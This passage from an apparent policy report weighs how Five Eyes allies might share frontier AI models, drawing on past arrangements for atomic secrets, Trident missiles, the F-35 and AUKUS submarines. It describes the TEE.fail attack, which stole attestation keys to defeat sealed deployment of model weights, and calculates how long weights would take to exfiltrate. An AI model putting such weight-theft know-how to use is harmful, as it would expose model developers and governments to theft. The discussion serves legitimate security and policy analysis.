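| Soviet Union, by about 1950 | Yes | Roughly, though Australia and New Zealand also feared Japan | Largely in Europe, but not over Suez or Vietnam |
| AI-assisted cyber attacks | Yes | Yes, among cyber-security agencies | On basic defences, but not on access to models |
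| China's progress in AI | Yes for spying, less clearly for Chinese models | Highest for the United States, which has a lead to lose | Partly |
| Loss of control | Yes, but no adversary | Unclear | No |
| Dependence on the United States | Not for the United States | No | No |

### What the public fears

Public opinion fits this pattern fairly well. In a survey published in July 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 3,605 Americans and about 28,000 people in 24 other countries which country posed the greatest threat to their own. The most common answer was China in the United States (42%) and Australia, and Russia in Britain. In Canada, 59% named the United States, although more than half of Canadians also called it their most important ally.

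Pew also asked about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, as were 49% of Australians, 45% of Canadians and 39% of Britons, compared with a median of 34% across all 25 countries. People in these four countries are more worried about AI than most, and by similar amounts, even though they disagree about which countries threaten them. Pew didn't survey New Zealand. It did its interviews before Mythos Preview and the June order, and it asked about daily life, so we can infer little from the answers about views on national security.

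### Is the common threat weaker?

The common threat over AI is weaker than the Soviet threat was by 1950 in terms of who the adversary is and how to respond. It is harder to call it weaker in terms of severity and priority. The six cyber agencies were more explicit about the danger in June 2026 than Truman's advisers were in 1945, at least in the public parts of the advisers' memorandum. Someone judging the UKUSA partnership's prospects by its founding papers alone might have thought its common threat rather vague.

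A more basic difference is that sharing intelligence about the Soviet Union reduced the Soviet threat and did no harm unless somebody leaked it. With AI, the partners may fear the thing they would be sharing. If Britain and the United States both fear that criminals will obtain a model that can hack computers, giving British defenders the weights helps them prepare but also gives criminals another place to steal them from. If both fear losing control of a model, another government running its own copy adds another place where that could happen. Allies who agree completely about such a danger could therefore decide that only one of them should hold the weights.

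This objection applies only weakly to sharing findings, which informs a partner of a danger without giving anyone the model. Hosted access falls between sharing findings and sharing weights. Britain's AISI could test American models for the dangers that both governments fear without receiving the weights.

### The partnership after the Soviet Union

The Five Eyes kept sharing intelligence after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and they still do. The partnership does not seem to have weakened in the decade before the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave its members a new common enemy, which suggests that such an enemy is not essential. The NSA lost roughly a third of its workforce in the 1990s but kept its partners. When its main computers failed for about three days in January 2000, GCHQ took over some of the work.

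Walt offers a good explanation for this. Once allies have built common institutions, many people's careers depend on them, and keeping the shared equipment and procedures takes fewer resources than creating them did. By Walsh's account, the Five Eyes members had common security procedures, code words and training, and each covered its own region of the world. If the United States had ended the arrangement, it would have had to replace GCHQ's coverage as well as its goodwill. Walt also thinks that alliances last longer when their members feel they belong to one community, and Bock's finding about democracies is consistent with this.

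The 1990s are an imperfect test of whether habit alone can sustain cooperation, because the partners still had reasons to watch Russia, Iraq, terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. These smaller threats may have helped keep them cooperating. Walt doubted in 1997 that NATO could last very long without a large enemy. NATO has since grown from 16 countries to 32, but Russia's wars against Ukraine have given it a large enemy again.

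Even if habit did replace the common enemy, it did so after more than 40 years of cooperation under the old threat, which Walt thought partly explained NATO's ability to take on new problems. Allies have no comparable history of sharing models. A supporter of a Five Eyes for AI can reply that the existing agencies could take on the new work, and they have already done so in a small way. In April 2024 the cyber-security agencies of all five countries published joint advice on running AI systems securely, which included keeping the weights in isolated, tightly restricted storage. The advice was voluntary, but the people who wrote it already trusted one another.

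But the agencies with this habit do not control the models. The NSA's cyber-security director signed the June statement alongside his British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts. Ten days earlier, the Commerce Department had issued the order that cut off their countries. Its export-control officials do not have an 80-year partnership with GCHQ to protect.

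## Allied precedents for sharing weapons and software

Intelligence agencies have given one another capabilities that did fairly narrow jobs, such as the Purple machine and XKeyscore, while defence ministries have shared much bigger ones. The United States has helped allies to acquire nuclear warheads, ballistic missiles and stealth fighters, and has promised one of them submarine reactors. Like model weights, all of these keep working for years after delivery. In each case, the United States kept something back and the ally gave up some independence.

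### Nuclear weapons

Britain was at first ahead of the United States in research on the atomic bomb. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists set out how to build a uranium bomb, and President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British thought their science was better and were unenthusiastic. A year later the Americans had the Manhattan Project, and Britain could not find the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge worried that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". A country that hopes to trade its AI talent for access to models runs the same risk, because that talent is worth less to the supplier once the supplier has caught up.

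Under the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), which Roosevelt and Churchill reached in August 1943, neither the United States nor Britain could use the atomic bomb against others, or tell others about it, without its partner's consent. Scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange information freely. The two countries would share knowledge of how to design and run the large plants only by special arrangement, case by case. The American president would decide what share Britain got of any commercial benefits after the war.

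In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed to continue full collaboration after the war until both chose to end it, but Roosevelt told nobody in his government. In November 1945 President Truman signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Truman later insisted that the promise covered only basic science. Some American officials also doubted that they should help build plutonium reactors in Britain because it was so exposed to attack.

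Congress then prohibited sharing nuclear information through the McMahon Act of August 1946, according to *What's the context* (2022) on History of Government, a blog by British government historians. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken while Congress was considering the bill, which helped those who wanted secrecy. Congress could similarly override an AI agreement that rested only on a president's word.

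The cut-off slowed the British bomb project but did not stop it. In January 1947 a few ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. British scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project still had the knowledge they had gained there, which no law could take away. Britain also had uranium ore to trade. A 1946 arrangement gave it half of the newly available supply, which was more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. In January 1948 the United States obtained most of the ore, and Britain in return received information in nine agreed areas, though less than it wanted. The exposure of Klaus Fuchs in 1950 ended what little hope remained of a joint programme.

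Cooperation resumed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The following summer, Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon designs, but only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on atomic weapons. By then Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. The UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), usually called the Mutual Defence Agreement, sets out the terms. Each country would share the information it judged necessary to improve the other's weapon designs and manufacture. The United States would sell Britain one complete submarine propulsion plant and the knowledge needed to build more.

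Under their atomic energy agreement, neither Britain nor the United States would transfer finished weapons. A recipient could use the information only for defence plans in both countries' interests. It could not pass the information to a third country without consent or let its security fall below the standards of 1958. Either side could stop the exchange of information after ten years, and then every five years, if it gave a year's notice. A 1959 amendment let Britain buy weapon parts other than warheads, according to *Atomic Energy (Anglo-American Agreement)* in Hansard, the parliamentary record.

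The agreement is still in force, and no part of it has had an expiry date since November 2024, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *USA* (2025). According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, it has significantly reduced Britain's costs while leaving the country with an "operationally independent" deterrent. The two governments settle disagreements by consultation, without a court or tribunal.

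Britain lost some freedom by testing its warheads in Nevada from 1962. When the United States stopped testing in 1992, Britain had to stop too.

The Mutual Defence Agreement is the closest precedent for sharing the know-how behind a frontier model. It also resembles weight transfer because neither country could take back what it had shared. But the United States gave bomb designs to a country that already had bombs, so the exchange improved Britain's arsenal without creating a new nuclear power. By the same rule, the United States would share weights only with an ally that had already trained a near-frontier model, and none of the other Five Eyes countries has a leading developer of its own.

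### Trident

Britain uses American missiles to carry its nuclear warheads. The United States agreed to sell it Polaris missiles in 1963, and the two governments extended the agreement to the Trident II missile in 1982. Britain has title to 58 missiles from a common pool, rather than to specific missiles, and the US Navy stores and services the pool at Kings Bay, Georgia. British submarines load their missiles there and take them to Scotland, where Britain fits warheads that it builds itself with some American parts.

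At sea, Britain has full custody of its Trident missiles. Only the prime minister can order a launch, and the crew needs no American code to carry it out. But Britain depends on the United States to service and replace the missiles. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an independent inquiry whose chairmen included two former defence secretaries, judged that if the United States withdrew its help completely, the British deterrent would probably have a life expectancy "measured in months rather than years".

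The nearest AI equivalent is a sealed model whose keys last a year or two, so the ally could run it that long without contacting the supplier. In the earlier example of a sealed deployment, if the supplier promised more than about seven months' notice, its threat would no longer deter a breach. The United States can be more generous with Trident because Britain has little to gain by misusing a missile, and everyone would notice if it did. A government could misuse a model every day without outsiders noticing.

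### The F-35

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the United States developed with money from eight partner countries. Belfield proposed the programme as a model for an AI partnership. The partners' jets run finished programs that are very hard to alter, and the United States kept the source code, the version that programmers write and can change.

Britain wanted the F-35's software code so that it could upgrade its jets without American help. It was the programme's only top-tier partner and had contributed $2 billion (Moore, Young and colleagues, *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*, 2010). In 2005 the House of Commons Defence Committee questioned whether Britain should stay in the programme without "Sovereign Capability", the ability to maintain and upgrade the aircraft independently. A year later the committee told the government to prepare a "plan B" with other aircraft.

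President Bush and Prime Minister Blair seemed to have settled the dispute in May 2006. In a joint statement reported by FlightGlobal, they promised that Britain would retain "operational sovereignty" over its jets. That December, Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, said the Pentagon had assured him of an unbroken British chain of command, according to The Independent.

In November 2009 an American official told Reuters that no partner in the F-35 fighter programme would get the aircraft's source code. The United States would write the upgrades itself and distribute them. Eight countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, had helped pay for development (Defense Industry Daily, *F-35 JSF Program*). Britain's defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage. An observer quoted in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) attributed the decision to doubts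 about people from other European countries who worked for the British. In 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general had warned that F-35 technology might have leaked through BAE Systems, a British company, although the report mostly criticised the Pentagon's own checks.

The partners did get some control. British, Australian and Canadian staff write their own mission data, the files that help a jet recognise and counter threats such as enemy radar. They do this at a shared laboratory on an American air base in Florida, according to Janes. An AI supplier could similarly let an ally's engineers adapt a model with their own data inside the supplier's facility, without handing over the weights.

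Partners' worries about dependence returned in March 2025, after Washington had cut off aid to Ukraine and European newspapers had revived an old claim that the F-35 might have a kill switch. Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) reported that the Pentagon's programme office denied the claim. It also quoted the analyst Stacie Pettyjohn, who agreed but said that without American parts, maintenance and computer networks the jets "would quickly be hobbled". Trevithick and Rogoway (2025), in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, add that many of the electronic units are sealed to comply with export controls, and that users must return them to designated facilities for repair.

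Israel negotiated the right to run its F-35s outside the American logistics network and install its own software, though it still needs spare parts from abroad. Turkey was one of the programme's eight international partners, but the United States expelled it in 2019 after it bought Russian air-defence missiles, and withheld jets Turkey had already paid for. Buyers could therefore negotiate how much they depended on the United States, but helping to pay for development did not protect Turkey from expulsion.

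An ally in good standing can also suffer from the supplier's failures. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the share of time that F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% to 44%, according to *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

### The AUKUS submarines

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021, mainly to equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The United States plans to sell Australia at least three from the early 2030s. Britain and Australia will then build a new class of submarine, with reactors from Rolls-Royce in England.

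The reactors for Australia's submarines are to arrive as complete, welded units, with enough fuel to last the life of the submarine. Australia will own and run them and dispose of the waste, but it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. That promise matters as much as the welded unit, because the highly enriched uranium in the reactors would have to be chemically processed before it could be used in a bomb, and Australia has no plant that could do so. By contrast, someone who broke into a sealed AI server and took the weights would need only ordinary AI chips to use them.

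Under AUKUS, Australia will be less independent than Britain became after 1958, because it will receive submarine reactors without the knowledge to build them. Britain bought one American propulsion plant along with that knowledge and now supplies reactors itself. Australia, Britain or the United States can also end their agreement on naval reactors with a year's notice, and American law requires the president to certify, before any submarine sale, that it would not weaken the US submarine fleet.

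The three governments reaffirmed their commitment to AUKUS in the *AUKUS Defence Ministerial Joint Statement* (UK Government, 2026), but Australia has yet to receive a reactor. AUKUS is therefore evidence that allies will accept a sealed capability, but it doesn't yet show that the arrangement works over a submarine's life.

| | What the ally can do alone | What it needs the supplier for | Closest form of AI sharing |
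|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Defence Agreement | Design and build warheads and reactors | New information, some parts and materials | Exchange of know-how, or weight transfer |
| Trident | Launch the missiles it has on board | Servicing and replacement missiles | Sealed deployment with long-lasting keys |
| F-35 | Fly its own missions | Software changes, repairs, parts, data networks | Sealed deployment that needs constant support |
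| AUKUS | Run the reactor for the submarine's life | The reactor, its fuel and much of the expertise | Sealed deployment with a single key |

### Can a supplier seal a model?

Sealing a model relies on confidential computing. When the partner's machine starts, its processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The supplier checks this signed report, called an attestation, and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights.

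Companies already sell versions of this. Nvidia builds the protection into its main AI chips, and in 2025 Google began letting customers run its Gemini models in their own data centres, including some with no internet connection. The customers it announced included government agencies in Singapore, so at least one leading developer has been willing to put closed models on a foreign government's premises.

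The seal is much less certain to hold against a government determined to break it. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign attestations. With a stolen signing key, an ordinary computer can pass for a sealed one, and the supplier would send it the key to the weights. The researchers showed that the stolen keys could also undermine Nvidia's protection.

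Intel and AMD do not claim to stop attackers who have physical access to the machine, and the host of a sealed deployment always has it. The supplier could put the servers in an enclosure that erases its keys when somebody opens it. Banks use small devices that do this, but AI servers fill whole racks, draw a lot of power and need cooling and repairs. Nobody has publicly shown that an enclosure that large can withstand a state laboratory with months to work on it.

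The supplier could also post guards. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in several European countries, and Trevithick and Rogoway note that the bombs would leave American custody only shortly before an approved use. American staff could similarly watch a sealed data centre in an allied country for tampering. But Americans would then control the building, which might not satisfy a host government worried about depending on the United States.

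Limiting how much data leaves the machines would also slow a thief who attacked through software instead. Each server in the earlier example produces 2,000 words a second, or about 12 kilobytes. If the thief took over one server and made it send out the 1,000-gigabyte file at that rate, the theft would take more than two and a half years. The limit protects a large deployment much less, because all 29 of that imaginary government's servers could each send a different part and finish in about 33 days.

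The ally also has to trust the seal, because it cannot look inside to check that the model isn't copying its secrets to the supplier. F-35 users had a similar worry about the jet's logistics network, and several worked on firewalls to stop it from sending their data to the United States. An ally could protect its secrets by controlling everything that enters or leaves the sealed machines. That would make it harder for the supplier to see misuse, so the partners would have to agree on what the supplier may observe.

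### Where the precedents fail

A thief who steals a jet needs factories to make another. Even after Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in 1945, it needed four more years and enormous plants to test one. A state that stole model weights could make any number of copies and start using them as soon as it had enough chips. The United States could therefore accept risks in sharing hardware with allies that would be much more serious in sharing weights.

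Weapons also wear out, so their owners depend on the supplier for parts. Weights do not wear out, and the chips that run them fail slowly. If 5% of an ally's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 77% would still work after five years. If the weights were transferred, the ally could also buy different chips, so the supplier would have little leverage beyond the promise of better models. Under sealed deployment, the weights would run only on equipment the supplier approved, which would restore some of the dependence that F-35 users complain about.

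Governments paid for these weapons and could decide who received them. The Pentagon alone planned to buy more than 2,400 F-35s, so it had great influence over the terms on which allies joined the program. Its control was incomplete because the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, kept important rights to the technical data. The U.S. government has much less influence over a frontier model that a company built with private money for millions of other customers.

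The British dispute over the F-35 code ran from 2004 to at least 2009, before Britain had any of the jets in service. Negotiations that slow would last several times longer than a frontier model keeps its lead, so allies would need terms that covered models not yet trained. The Mutual Defence Agreement is a partial precedent. Its rules on weapon information also cover what the United States and Britain learn later, so they did not need a new treaty for each warhead.
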